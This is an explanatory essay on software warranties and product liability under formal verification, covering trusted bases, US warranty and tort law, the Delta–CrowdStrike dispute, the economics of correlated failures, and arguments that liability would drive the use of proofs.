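# Software warranties and liability under formal verification

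## What a proof of correctness guarantees and what warranty and liability mean

A warranty is a promise about a product, and liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Most software makers sell under licence terms that disclaim warranties and cap damages, and they seldom pay when a defect causes financial loss or harms someone's health. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $1.56 trillion for the cost of software failures in the United States in 2022.

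One old defence of this arrangement is that nobody knows how to write a program without bugs. Even Kaner, who became a lawyer because he saw liability as part of the cure for bad software, accepted this in *Software Liability* (1997) and warned that too much pressure to make perfect products would bankrupt the whole industry.

Formal verification puts that defence in doubt. Engineers use it to prove mathematically that a program meets a stated specification for every input the proof covers. For decades such proofs took years of expert work, and few companies attempted them. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

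A proof of what a program does could be a reason to hold its maker responsible for the program, or a reason to protect the maker from lawsuits. Which is right depends partly on what the proof establishes, which is less than the word "proved" suggests, and partly on what makers of any product already owe the people it hurts.

### How engineers prove a program correct

An infusion pump is a bedside machine that pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate the nurse sets. Suppose its manufacturer wants to prove that the software never delivers more than 10 units in any hour.

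The work begins with a specification, the precise statement of what the program must or must not do. Precision takes some care even here. If "any hour" meant any hour by the clock, a pump could give 10 units at 10:55 and another 10 at 11:05 and still comply. A better version uses a sliding window. Let d(s) be the dose that the software orders in minute s. Then for every minute t,

d(t − 59) + d(t − 58) + … + d(t) ≤ 10.

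Specifications vary in how much they require, from the absence of run-time errors to full correctness against detailed requirements (Rushby, 2009, *Software Verification and System Assurance*). The pump's rule requires little, since software that never started the motor would satisfy it.

Next, the engineers need a mathematical model of the program and of the machine that runs it. The closer the model is to the real program and machine, the fewer gaps the proof leaves. A proof about a design, for example, does not cover mistakes that a programmer makes when turning the design into code. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner, the company Theorem, worked at the lowest practical level. They compiled each library, together with a small existing test program, into one executable file for a type of processor called RISC-V, then combined that file with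 formal models of the processor and the Linux operating system.

Someone then has to build the proof, usually by induction for a rule like the pump's. The engineer shows that the rule holds when the pump starts, and that no single event (a key press, a sensor reading, a tick of the clock) can take the software from a state that satisfies the rule to one that breaks it. This finite argument covers an unlimited number of cases, while testing covers only some of them. In the Anthropic project, Claude wrote the proofs, which typically ran to about 600,000 lines.

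Nobody reads a 600,000-line proof, so a program called a proof checker checks it, accepting the proof only if every step follows. It therefore doesn't matter whether a professor or an AI model wrote the proof. The checker can be very small. Rushby gives the core of one, HOL Light, as about 400 lines of code.

A proof of correctness always shows that if its assumptions hold, a stated property holds for all inputs. In the Anthropic project, the property was that the program ends normally, without memory errors or failed internal checks, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Such a theorem can disappoint either because an assumption is false or because the property is not the one people needed.

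### What a proof takes on trust

The trusted base of a proof is everything the proof assumes without proving. Lim and colleagues divide it into the specification, the model of the environment, and the proof checker.

The specification belongs there because no checker can tell whether a theorem is the right one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for cryptographic proof systems, points out that a misstated theorem passes the checker and establishes nothing. In an example constructed by Lim and colleagues, a library lets a program open a stream of data, read from it in pieces, and close it. The test program that serves as the specification reads only once. The proof succeeds for every input up to 64 megabytes, but any ordinary program that reads twice can run past the end of the data.

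*What the Proofs Assume* sets out the environment that the proofs of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware), depend on. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware behaves as the model predicts, and that other devices with direct access to memory do not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through timing. Proofs can also depend on ordinary tools. The trusted base in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which describes a small kernel verified with AI agents, includes a Python script that translates the compiled kernel into a form the checker can read.

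The seL4 team regards its list of assumptions as useful, because a reviewer can concentrate on a few short, explicit items instead of trusting many thousands of lines of code. This seems right, but someone must still examine those items, and some of them concern the physical world, which no proof can cover.

Checkers also have bugs. *Keel* (2026) found 13 in one built for use inside the Linux kernel, including proof steps that it silently left unchecked. Rushby nonetheless ranked prover bugs as the smallest risk, behind errors in the formal statements and then gaps in coverage. He knew of no false theorem from a major verification system that had found its way into use. He had established, heavily used provers in mind, so his view is compatible with *Keel*'s findings. He suggested that, after careful scrutiny, an assessor might put the chance of a flaw at roughly 1 in 10,000 for the formal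 statements, about the same for gaps in coverage, and 1 in 100,000 or less for the prover. These figures are one expert's judgements, not measurements, but their ordering fits most of what has been found since.

Rushby also distinguishes correct software, which meets its requirements, from perfect software, which never fails and so must have the right requirements too. Advertising tends to blur the two. A proof can show that software is correct, but an injured patient cares whether it is perfect. Kaner ran into the same difficulty when he tried to define a software defect for legal purposes. If a defect is a failure to meet the specification, a program that wrecks a customer's hard disk in a way the specification never mentioned has no defect. If a defect is anything that makes the program unfit for use, a seller may be liable for building an unusable interface exactly as the customer ordered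 it.

### Three ways a maker can owe money

In the United States, these rules are mostly state law, so details vary by state. The main legal grounds for compensation for a defective product are breach of warranty, negligence and strict product liability. The Congressional Research Service, in *Products Liability* (2014), also lists misrepresentation but notes that claimants rarely rely on it.

Breach of warranty is close to breach of contract. It rests on the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that most states have adopted for sales of goods. An express warranty is a promise about the product that the seller makes in words. Under New York's version, *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (New York State Senate, 2014), any statement of fact about the goods creates an express warranty if it becomes part of the basis of the bargain, even if the seller does not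 say "guarantee" or intend to give one. A brochure stating that the pump cannot exceed 10 units an hour would very probably qualify. Mere praise, such as calling the pump's software superb, does not count. An implied warranty is a promise that courts read into a sale unless the seller validly excludes it. The main one is that the goods are fit for ordinary use.

The claimant has to show that the seller gave a warranty, that the buyer relied on it and that the product did not meet it. The claimant does not have to show that the seller was careless. In *Forbes v. General Motors*, a driver whose air bag had not deployed in a crash could rely on the owner's manual, which stated that it would, and did not have to prove a defect.

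The buyer can sue, but it is less certain that a patient can. The New York State Senate's *Third Party Beneficiaries of Warranties Express or Implied* (2014) extends warranties to any natural person who suffers bodily injury and whom the seller could reasonably expect the goods to affect. That plausibly covers a patient attached to a hospital's pump. The matching Pennsylvania section, as printed by the legal database Trellis, names only the buyer's family, household and house guests, categories that don't apply when the buyer is a hospital.

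Sellers can contract out of much of this. Section 2-316 of the Code lets them exclude the implied warranty of fitness for ordinary use if the exclusion mentions "merchantability" and, in a written contract, is conspicuous. Kaner reads the Code as not allowing sellers to disclaim express warranties at all. They can still limit the remedy, though. The New York State Senate's *Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy* permits clauses that exclude consequential losses unless the clauses are unconscionable, and presumes that they are when the loss is bodily injury from consumer goods. It is doubtful that a pump bought by a hospital counts as consumer goods.

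Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Anyone to whom the maker owed a duty of care can sue, with or without a contract. The claimant must prove the duty, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused. Judges and juries generally weigh the burden of an extra precaution against its benefit, and they require reasonable safety, not perfection. For software, Kaner expected them to consider whether the company knew of the problem, how carefully it analysed safety, how thoroughly it tested and whether it followed industry standards. A contract can shift much of this risk between the manufacturer and the hospital, but the patient is not a party to it. Under the economic loss rule, US courts generally leave purely financial loss from a product, such as the hospital's cost of replacing its pumps, to contract law.

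Under strict product liability, anyone whom a defective product injures, or whose property it damages, can recover compensation by proving the defect and the causal link, even if the maker took every possible precaution. Kaner's example is a car accident that happens shortly after the brake software crashes. Whether the manufacturer made a reasonable effort to make the brakes safe would matter in a negligence suit but not in a strict liability suit. Contracts protect developers least against strict liability. *Civil Law and the Development of Software Engineering* (Shapiro, 1996), an overview by a non-lawyer, concludes that a well-written contract protects a developer to a large extent "except for strict liability".

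Many courts reserve true strict liability for manufacturing defects, where one unit departs from its design, and judge designs and warnings by a standard close to negligence. Most software faults look like design defects, because every copy of a program has the same bug.

Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), many have held that it is not, because they reserved the term for tangible things. Some recent decisions have treated it as one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a court treated a chatbot as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but dismissed the parts about what the chatbot had said. The argument that software is not a product mostly doesn't apply to the pump, which is a physical device with software inside, but it would apply to an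 app that calculated doses on a nurse's phone.

### Four ways the pump can fail

A patient could still come to harm after the manufacturer finishes its proof. Of the four failures below, the proof rules out only the arithmetic overflow.

An overflow happens when a number is too large for the space the program reserves for it. If the pump keeps its running total in a 16-bit counter, the largest value is 65,535. One more step returns the counter to zero, the check against the limit passes, and the pump keeps running. An overflow may give no warning. Bernardi and colleagues show the same short factorial program in two languages. For the factorial of 30, one version returns the correct 33-digit answer, and the other returns a wrong 18-digit answer without a warning. A proof for the pump would fail at the step where the counter returns to zero, so the engineers would find the bug before it affected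 a patient, provided that their model uses the machine's limited integers and not unlimited ones.

A wrong dose limit is a failure of the specification. Suppose someone types 100 where the clinicians meant 10, and the engineers prove that the pump never exceeds 100. If the pump then delivers more than 10 units, it breaches a warranty of "no more than 10 units" but not a warranty that the software "meets its specification". Similar errors occur in medicine. Bernardi and colleagues recount how women in England missed their final invitation to breast screening, which the official report attributed to a mismatch between how the national service specifications expressed age and how the computer system defined it.

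The proof assumes that the pump's sensor reports the syringe's width correctly. The width matters because the same push on the plunger expels more drug from a wide syringe than from a narrow one. If a faulty sensor reports a narrow syringe when the nurse has fitted a wide one, the pump may expel two units for every unit the software orders. The software's orders would still stay under the limit, as the proof guarantees, but the patient would receive twice the dose ordered.

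Finally, the screen can mislead the nurse. If the decimal point is faint, she may set 8 units an hour instead of 0.8. Eight is under the limit and may be the right rate for another patient. Manufacturers cannot simply blame the user for such an error. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Bartholomew*, a car rolled backwards and injured its driver because the transmission could appear to be in "Park" without having engaged, and the jury found Ford negligent.

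### Five positions

Some people would leave software to contract, with buyers and sellers agreeing on who carries which risk and at what price. Others would make vendors liable for harm caused by their defects, expecting this to push them towards verification. A narrower proposal would base warranties on proofs, in which the seller promises the property it has proved and pays if that property fails. Another group would reward verification with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a maker from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. Sceptics would give proofs no special legal weight, because so much harm comes from the specifications, devices and screens that a proof assumes are correct.

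## The case for leaving software to contract

Defenders of the present arrangement argue that a buyer and a seller are better able to judge how much reliability is worth paying for than a court is after something has gone wrong. Even Kaner, a supporter of liability, wrote that in a free country a buyer should be able to ask for a product "sooner, cheaper, and less reliable" and promise not to sue. Defenders rarely argue that software is reliable enough.

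Kaner called this approach commercial risk management. The parties decide who bears which losses and insure against the ones they do not want to bear. The government only has to interpret and enforce their agreement. The main alternative is legal pressure on makers to improve their products. Kaner favoured a good deal of that pressure but also thought it paternalistic, because the legal system decides for everybody which risks they may take. Those decisions affect prices, schedules and which products reach the market.

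### Why buyers might do without a guarantee

Vendors of general-purpose software do not know what their customers will do with it. The same spreadsheet program may hold a wedding guest list or a bank's trading positions. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing data to a bug. The loss would be $100 for 999 of them and $1 million for the last. Expected losses come to about $11,000 a year, so a vendor that cannot tell its customers apart must charge each of them about $11 more a year to fund a full guarantee. The 999 would each pay $11 for cover worth $1 to them, and most would prefer the cheaper program without it. The large customer knows what it stands to lose, and it can insure, keep a second system or negotiate its own terms.

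Large customers negotiate their contracts. A developer who builds a program for one client usually promises specific functions and accepts liability for delivering them late or wrong, because the client could hire another developer.

Small makers and open-source authors are the hardest cases for imposing liability. A two-person company could not survive one large claim. An open-source author typically publishes code for free, so there is no sales revenue to fund a guarantee, and the author may not know that a bank has built the code into its payment system. Proofs do not remove this difficulty. The libraries that Anthropic verified were open source, and proving a property of a free library does not make someone a seller who could guarantee it.

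### What happens to a claim under US law

Suppose a small building firm pays $500 for a program that adds up the costs of a job. A bug drops one line from the total. The firm bids $80,000 too low, wins the contract and does the work at a loss. It asks the vendor for $80,000.

The first legal question is whether the Uniform Commercial Code applies, since its article on sales covers goods, meaning roughly things that can be moved. A program sold on a disc fits that definition, but one that runs on the vendor's computers and is used through a browser looks more like a service. Courts have mostly applied the Code to off-the-shelf software, directly or by analogy, and in mixed deals they tend to ask whether goods or services predominate. Whether the Code applies matters less than one might expect. Where it does, the vendor can exclude its implied warranties, and where it does not, most of those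 warranties never arise, because the general law of contract implies fewer promises about quality.

Many licences contain a paragraph in capital letters because section 2-316 requires a conspicuous mention of merchantability. The MIT License, among the most widely used open-source licences, offers software "as is" and "without warranty of any kind", and then names merchantability, all in capitals. The words "as is" would usually be enough, since under the section they exclude all implied warranties unless the circumstances indicate otherwise. The Code also implies a warranty of fitness for a particular purpose when the seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer relies on the seller's judgement. A vendor selling to thousands of strangers seldom knows what each buyer needs, but the same paragraph of the licence excludes this warranty too.

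Express warranties are harder to remove. Under section 2-316, courts must reconcile a promise with a conflicting disclaimer if they reasonably can, and otherwise disregard the disclaimer. If the vendor's website stated that the program's totals were always right, the builder would have a good argument, although a clause making the written licence the entire agreement might keep that statement out of evidence. Vendors therefore take care to promise little. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, in its report for the quarter to April 2026, says its cloud services are typically warranted to perform in line with "general industry standards that are reasonably applicable" and materially as the online help describes. Because industry standards tolerate bugs, a customer would struggle to prove a breach of that warranty.

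Even when a warranty claim is valid, section 2-719 lets the seller limit the buyer to repair, replacement or a refund. The seller can also exclude consequential losses, which result from the buyer's use of the product, and the $80,000 is such a loss. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware quotes a typical pair of clauses from a contract between two companies, Chatham and Milhaus. The clauses barred both sides from recovering "special, consequential, indirect" and similar damages and, with three exceptions, capped any other damages at the total fees due. Under clauses like these, the builder would recover at most $500.

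Businesses seldom persuade a court that such a clause is unconscionable. But if the contract's only remedy fails of its essential purpose, for instance because the vendor cannot fix the bug and will not refund the price, the buyer regains the Code's ordinary remedies. Courts disagree about whether a separate exclusion of consequential losses also becomes unenforceable, and the outcome for the builder depends on which view the court takes.

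The firm might sue in tort instead, for negligence or strict product liability. But the low bid cost it only money, so the economic loss rule would generally limit it to claims under its contract.

One argument for the rule is that two parties who bargained over a risk have presumably priced it, and a tort claim would let the buyer shift back to the vendor a risk it accepted for a lower price. Another is that financial losses spread in a way that injuries do not. Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, points out that a vendor might foresee that a bad update would ground flights but could hardly predict what grounded flights would cost unknown third parties. Courts make exceptions, as with professional malpractice, but these usually involve a duty to a particular client rather than to an undefined group.

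Finally, the firm must prove that the defect more probably than not caused the loss. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the vendor wins. An employee may have typed over a formula, or the firm might have bid low anyway to win the work. Evidence that the vendor was careless in general is not enough. Kaner explains that a company's failure to follow an industry standard counts in negligence only if the claimant shows that this failure caused the harm.

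### Delta against CrowdStrike

A much larger customer, Delta Air Lines, is now testing the same rules. On 19 July 2024, a defective update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta cancelled 7,000 flights, disrupting travel for 1.4 million passengers. The airline put its cost at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel (Stempel, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). CrowdStrike's lawyer said the company's liability should be less than $10 million (Associated Press, *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame*, 2024).

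The gap between those figures comes largely from the contract. The companies' June 2022 agreement excludes consequential damages and limits the parties' liability, and lost revenue from cancelled flights is close to a textbook consequential loss. So when Delta sued in October 2024, it also brought claims that do not depend on the contract's promises, including gross negligence, computer trespass, fraud and strict product liability. CrowdStrike replied, in a filing reported by NBC Philadelphia, that Georgia's economic loss rule "specifically precludes Delta's efforts to recover through tort claims".

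In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed much of the case to continue. She found that Delta had alleged enough to support a claim of gross negligence, which is roughly a failure to take even slight care. Delta mainly alleges that CrowdStrike would have caught the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. Delta also claims trespass, arguing that it had opted out of automatic updates and so had not given CrowdStrike permission to install this one. These claims matter because courts in many states will not let a contract excuse gross negligence, and the duty to stay out of other people's computers does not come from a contract.

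Press accounts differ on whether Delta's fraud claim survived. Stempel reports that a narrowed version did, about a promise not to introduce an "unauthorized back door". CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* lists the claim as dismissed, but the passage it quotes rejects only allegations about misrepresentations made before the June 2022 agreement, which fits Stempel's version better. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim.

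The ruling is a limited victory for Delta. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* notes that a Georgia court may dismiss a complaint only if it is certain that no claim could be brought, which is an easy standard for a claimant to meet. Delta still has to prove its allegations and then get past the limits in its contract. The judge also wrote that she was not persuaded by its general arguments against the economic loss rule. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to cap any award in the "single-digit millions".

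The parties will also dispute causation. Other airlines recovered sooner, and CrowdStrike and Microsoft have blamed Delta's slow recovery on its outdated systems and its refusal of their help. If a jury agreed even in part, it would have to separate the losses any airline would have suffered on the first day from those a better-prepared airline would have avoided by the fifth day.

According to CrowdStrike's report for the quarter to April 2026, the case was still in discovery, when each side obtains evidence from the other. By then the outage had cost the company about $196 million net of insurance, which is the sum of that quarter's $18 million and the figures for the two previous financial years in CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*. Little of this seems to have gone to customers as damages. The company had offered to settle with some of them, but it describes the total offered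 as immaterial and expects its insurers to pay all of it.

In the ordinary course of business, CrowdStrike did offer its customers discounts, extra modules, free-standing services and longer subscriptions. It also reports that customers have delayed purchasing decisions since the outage, though it has kept most of its existing business. A defender of contract could say that the system worked, because customers renegotiated and most decided that the product was still worth having. But the same pattern would appear if switching were expensive and customers had few alternatives. Musser notes that four companies hold over half of the market for this kind of security software, and that CrowdStrike alone has a fifth.

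### Why vendors do not compete on guarantees

If buyers wanted guarantees, some vendor could probably win customers by offering one. Vacuum cleaner manufacturers give warranties, though partly because the law in most places requires them. A few software vendors sell narrow warranties, such as CrowdStrike's, which covers certain costs of a security breach. Broad guarantees remain rare partly for economic reasons, which would apply even if courts enforced every promise.

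Buyers cannot see how good a program is. Suppose a careful vendor spends an extra $20 on each copy, which saves the average buyer $50 in losses. Buyers would pay the $20 if they could tell the careful vendor's program from a careless one's. Because they cannot, they pay the same for both, and the careful vendor earns $20 less per copy than the careless one until it stops being careful or leaves the market. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang for a bad used car.

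A warranty ordinarily helps buyers judge quality, because it costs the maker of a good product little and the maker of a bad one a lot. But vendors have sometimes used licences to keep information from buyers. Kaner found a licence for the virus scanner Viruscan that barred customers from publishing reviews without the vendor's written consent. He also observed that companies measuring the cost of poor quality tend to count only their own costs, such as support calls, refunds and lost sales, so a bug that makes each customer lose a day's work may hardly appear in their accounts.

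Formal verification seems better suited to weakening this obstacle than the others, since a buyer's expert can run a proof checker without trusting the vendor. The expert would still have to judge whether the specification covers what the buyer needs.

Customers also affect whether software fails and how much the failure costs. Suppose a clinic's records system goes down one year in ten, and each outage costs the clinic $50,000. A backup system costing $2,000 a year would cut that loss to $10,000, saving $4,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying. If the vendor promised to cover the whole loss, the clinic would have no financial reason to buy the backup and would probably skip it. The vendor would then pay $5,000 a year on average and recover it through its prices, although a $2,000 backup would have cut the average loss to $1,000. A vendor can make the guarantee conditional on keeping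 backups, but then the two sides will argue about whether the customer kept them properly, much as Delta and CrowdStrike now argue about Delta's systems.

### One defect, every customer

The remaining obstacle is the hardest, and it concerns how losses are distributed over time. Take a vendor with 10,000 customers, each with a 0.2% chance a year of a failure that costs $50,000. The expected cost is

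10,000 × 0.002 × $50,000 = $1 million a year,

or $100 for each customer. If failures are independent of one another, as they might be when each depends on that customer's own faulty hardware, the vendor can expect about 20 a year. The number will vary, but not by much.

Now suppose that a single defect causes all the failures, so that either everybody fails or nobody does. The annual chance of failure is still 0.2% and the expected cost is still $1 million, but any failure now costs 10,000 × $50,000 = $500 million at once.

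| | Independent failures | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Most years | around 20 failures, costing about $1 million | no failures and no cost |
| Standard deviation of the yearly cost | $0.22 million | $22 million |
| Bad years | above $1.75 million less than once in 1,000 years | $500 million, on average once in 500 years |

The standard deviation, a measure of how much the yearly cost typically differs from its average, is 100 times larger in the shared case. This factor is the square root of the number of customers, so it grows as the vendor gains customers.

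A vendor whose failures are independent could guarantee its product by setting aside less than $2 million, but a vendor whose customers all share a defect cannot honestly make the same promise. If it has $30 million in assets, the defect would bankrupt it, and each customer would get $3,000 of the $50,000 owed. The guarantee would seem to be worth $100 a year to each customer but would be worth $6. It would also give the vendor too little incentive to prevent the defect, because the vendor would pay an average of $60,000 a year for a risk that costs its customers $1 million a year.

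Clauses that cap damages at the fees paid limit a vendor's total exposure. If 10,000 customers each pay $2,000 a year and can recover no more than that, the vendor owes at most $20 million, or one year's revenue. An insurer could instead pool the risks of many vendors whose defects are unrelated. Pooling works less well when the vendors rely on the same libraries or cloud provider, because they can all fail at once.

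Musser adds a reason the public might not want the vendor to pay in full. If a judgment bankrupted one of a handful of security companies, everyone who depended on that company would become easier to attack, whereas when a law firm closes after a malpractice judgment, its other clients can find new lawyers.

Cars also share designs, and that has not exempted car makers from liability. Musser answers that copies of a program are much more likely than cars to fail at the same time, because a bad update or an attack can affect all of them. Failures from a faulty brake design appear over months, which leaves time for a recall.

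That answer is only partly convincing, because vendors have some control over whether copies fail together. In the example, sending each update to 1% of customers first would cut the loss from $500 million to $5 million, if the defect showed up quickly. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike did not stage its update in this way. A rule that excused vendors because failures are correlated would also excuse the decision to release to everyone at once. The answer is more convincing for security flaws, which attackers can exploit everywhere in one night.

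Verification would make the shared event less likely but no less expensive. If a proof cut the annual chance from 0.2% to 0.02%, the expected cost would fall to $100,000 a year, but the event would still cost $500 million if it happened. Some flaws that a proof doesn't rule out, such as a mistake in the specification, are also present in every copy. A vendor with excellent proofs could therefore still have good reason to cap its liability.

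### Buyers who never bargained and people who never bought

Critics of the contract position reply that most buyers never bargained over the terms. Kaner wrote that a consumer buying a Microsoft product has no bargaining power. He thought freedom of contract made perfect sense between parties who can negotiate, but that courts and legislatures had stretched it to cover agreements that nobody negotiates. Some mass-market licences of his day excluded liability even for serious losses from defects that the publisher knew about when it shipped the product. He predicted that, without intense competition on quality, some companies would let their products get worse over time, which he thought would be very profitable for a few years but suicidal in the end.

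A defender can answer that competition protects consumers who do not negotiate, as it does when they buy milk. This depends on buyers being able to compare products, and while they can compare prices, they can hardly compare defect rates and seldom read the clauses that decide who pays. The defence from free choice is therefore weak in mass markets, for the same reason that good makers go unrewarded. The argument from widely differing uses is stronger, since a consumer might well refuse to pay for a bank's risks even with perfect information. It supports limiting what a buyer can recover, but it does not explain why a vendor should owe nothing for a defect it already knew about. The European Union does not let manufacturers contract out of their liability to people injured by defective products.

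People who have no contract with the vendor are in a worse position. Airline passengers sued CrowdStrike over the 2024 outage, claiming for losses such as missed work. A federal judge, Robert Pitman, dismissed the case in June 2025 because the federal Airline Deregulation Act pre-empted their state-law claims. Defenders of contract would recognise his economic argument, quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*, that security vendors facing such claims would have an incentive to change their services for airlines and charge more for them. The Fifth Circuit affirmed the dismissal without giving reasons in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026), an unpublished decision.

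The decision settles little about software in general, because it rested on a statute about airlines. A shopkeeper whose payment system went down that day would instead face the economic loss rule, and without a contract with CrowdStrike he would have no contract claim either.

Defenders of contract say that people who have no contract with a software vendor can look to whoever they did deal with. A passenger has a contract with the airline, the airline has one with the vendor, and each can bargain and insure. This is partly true. In May 2025 another federal judge held that Delta had to face a proposed class action from passengers who said it had unlawfully refused them full refunds. But a refund does not replace lost wages, and companies in such a chain often cannot pass their losses on. United Airlines sought payment from its insurer for the CrowdStrike outage, and Law360's *United's CrowdStrike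 Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports the insurer's reply that third parties had already compensated the airline in full.

Courts have rejected claims by people outside a contract even when the harm was physical. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co.*, a tenant fell on the stairs of his building during a New York blackout and sued the power company, Con Edison. New York's highest court held that the company owed a duty only to those it had contracted to supply, which on those stairs meant the landlord and not the tenant. Musser recounts that the court felt bound "to limit the legal consequences of wrongs to a controllable degree".

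That argument is about the amount of liability and doesn't depend on anyone's consent, so it could support a cap on liability just as well as it supports leaving outsiders with no claim. Musser, however, doubts that a simple cap would work. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a US commission on cyber defence, proposed limiting a developer's liability for vulnerabilities to 15% of its annual revenue. If the limit applied to each claimant separately, a vendor serving 425 large companies could owe 6,375% of its revenue. If it applied to all of them together, the first few to win a judgment might use up the full amount.

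Musser's preferred fix is to let a defendant combine such lawsuits into one compulsory class action, with a fund set at a percentage of the defendant's annual profits. Large customers could not opt out and sue for more, and a court would divide the fund between them and ordinary consumers.

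## The case for making vendors liable so that they verify

Some software engineers think proofs are rare because defects cost vendors so little. They believe the law has to change first, and that vendors will verify their programs once failures become expensive for them.

In *Appliances and Software* (2000), the computer scientist Daniel Berry asked why programmers hardly ever used formal methods, the family of mathematical techniques that includes formal verification. Researchers had spent years making the methods easier, more automatic and more fun, with little effect on practice. Civil engineers routinely calculate whether a bridge will carry its load before anyone builds it, without complaining that the mathematics stifles their creativity.

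Berry argued that a civil engineer's employer pays when the product fails. It may have to refund customers or compensate victims, and if it skipped the profession's accepted checks, it may also owe punitive damages. So the employer makes its engineers carry out and document the checks, and disciplines those who don't. Software makers faced no such pressure, and they had a strong incentive to release quickly because the first product on a market usually keeps most of it.

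### Four appliances and four programs

Berry drew his evidence from the four appliances and four pieces of software he bought in the two years to November 1999. All the appliances worked, although the video recorder needed a technician's visit because its manual left out a step. Adobe Acrobat Exchange worked well, and Microsoft Office mostly did, though it sometimes printed blanks in place of letters. Adobe Illustrator froze on both computers he tried, and a translation program never started. Neither program's maker answered his emails.

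He then compared the terms that came with the products.

| | Adobe Illustrator | Hoover vacuum cleaner | Sharp microwave oven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | works "substantially in accordance with the Documentation" | no original defects in material or workmanship | no defects in material or workmanship |
| Length | 90 days | one year | two years, longer for one part |
| Remedy | a new copy or a refund, at Adobe's choice | free repair, parts and labour included | repair or replacement, at Sharp's choice |
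| Consequential losses | excluded | no exclusion | excluded as far as the law permits |

He thought Adobe's remedy was nearly useless, since a new copy of a faulty program has the same fault. He believed appliance makers promised more because the law required it, and software makers promised almost nothing because neither the law nor their customers required more.

Berry called this evidence anecdotal and allowed that Windows, not Adobe, might have caused the trouble with Illustrator. Eight purchases by one person cannot show that warranties make products reliable. Reliability may instead lead to warranties, because a company whose vacuum cleaners seldom break can afford to guarantee them. Software, unlike a vacuum cleaner, also has to work on many different machines. Berry answered that his computers were standard models and that a television or video recorder is about as complex as many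 programs, which is a better answer for the translation program than for Office.

Hoover's wording would also have helped Berry less than he supposed. US courts have often read "material and workmanship" as excluding design mistakes, and most bugs are design mistakes. A Hoover-style promise might therefore cover little more than scratched discs, which software makers already replaced. Berry's argument depends instead on the implied warranty that goods are fit for ordinary use, with no disclaimer of that warranty.

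He limited the argument to mass-market software, and he conceded that clients who order a program for an aircraft, a car or a telephone network already negotiate warranties and liability.

The concession weakens his case more than he acknowledged. He expected the standard of care to include formal verification only for some life-critical systems, and thought inspection and basic testing would probably be enough for a solitaire game. But clients already get warranties for most life-critical software, so a law aimed at the mass market would mostly reach programs he did not expect anyone to formally verify. His proposal matters most for software between those extremes, such as operating systems and security tools, which many organisations depend on but whose terms few can negotiate.

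### Others who blame the missing liability

Berry was still making the argument in 2011, and others have made similar ones. In *proofs*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Buday (2018) quotes the software engineer Martyn Thomas, who wanted suppliers to describe their products in data sheets formal enough to support both proofs and warranties. Thomas complained that the industry would accept neither and that customers "continue to let them get away with it". His version improves on Berry's in one respect, because a buyer could hold the supplier to a precise specification without arguing over what "substantially" means. Buday replied that most software would never undergo formal verification. "Never" now looks too strong, because AI models can produce proofs for more than a hundred libraries in one project.

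In *When Formal Systems Kill*, Abramson and Pike (2011) asked how much verification a software engineer morally owes the public. Abramson is a philosopher, and Pike worked for Galois, a formal verification company. They wanted ethicists to help change what society expects of software, but they did not claim that engineers have a general duty to prove programs correct.

They also reported, awkwardly for Berry, that specialists in formal methods had expected lawsuits to become a main reason for adopting them, but the lawsuits had not come. The specialists thought that an injured customer would sue, experts would testify that good practice included proofs, and a company without proofs would lose. By 2011 this had been conventional wisdom for more than twenty years.

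Abramson and Pike offer a partial explanation, which they call the formal methods dilemma. If formal methods are a best practice, an engineer who doesn't use them is negligent or incompetent. But typical engineers could not use them, or could not spare the time, so the methods could not be a best practice. A court applying the ordinary standard of care would then excuse the vendor. Berry had a reply in the *T.J. Hooper* case, in which a court held a tugboat's operators liable for having no weather radio even though most boats had none. But one ruling is weak evidence of how courts will treat proofs.

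*AI and Liability* (2026), by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, makes the same incentive argument for AI products. It discusses a German ruling that made Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries, which tests had found to contain mistakes about 10% of the time. Schneier thinks it would be good if the ruling forced Google to invest until such errors were exceedingly rare. That investment would not be in formal verification, because nobody has a specification against which to prove that a summary is true.

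### When patching stops being cheap

Vendors have been able to fix programs after release instead of getting them right the first time. Abramson and Pike say this is why bugs cost software companies less than chip companies, whose customers need new hardware. In 2026, AI tools made it harder to rely on fixes after release.

Microsoft got early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws. ProPublica, which saw a recording and slides from a meeting in May, reports that in April the model found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, a widely used program for sharing documents. By mid-May it had found hundreds of serious bugs across Microsoft's products, and the company had not patched most of them. The SharePoint team planned to fix the critical ones first, the important ones in August, and about 300 "moderate" ones after that. On 14 July Microsoft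 released patches for more than 600 bugs, a record.

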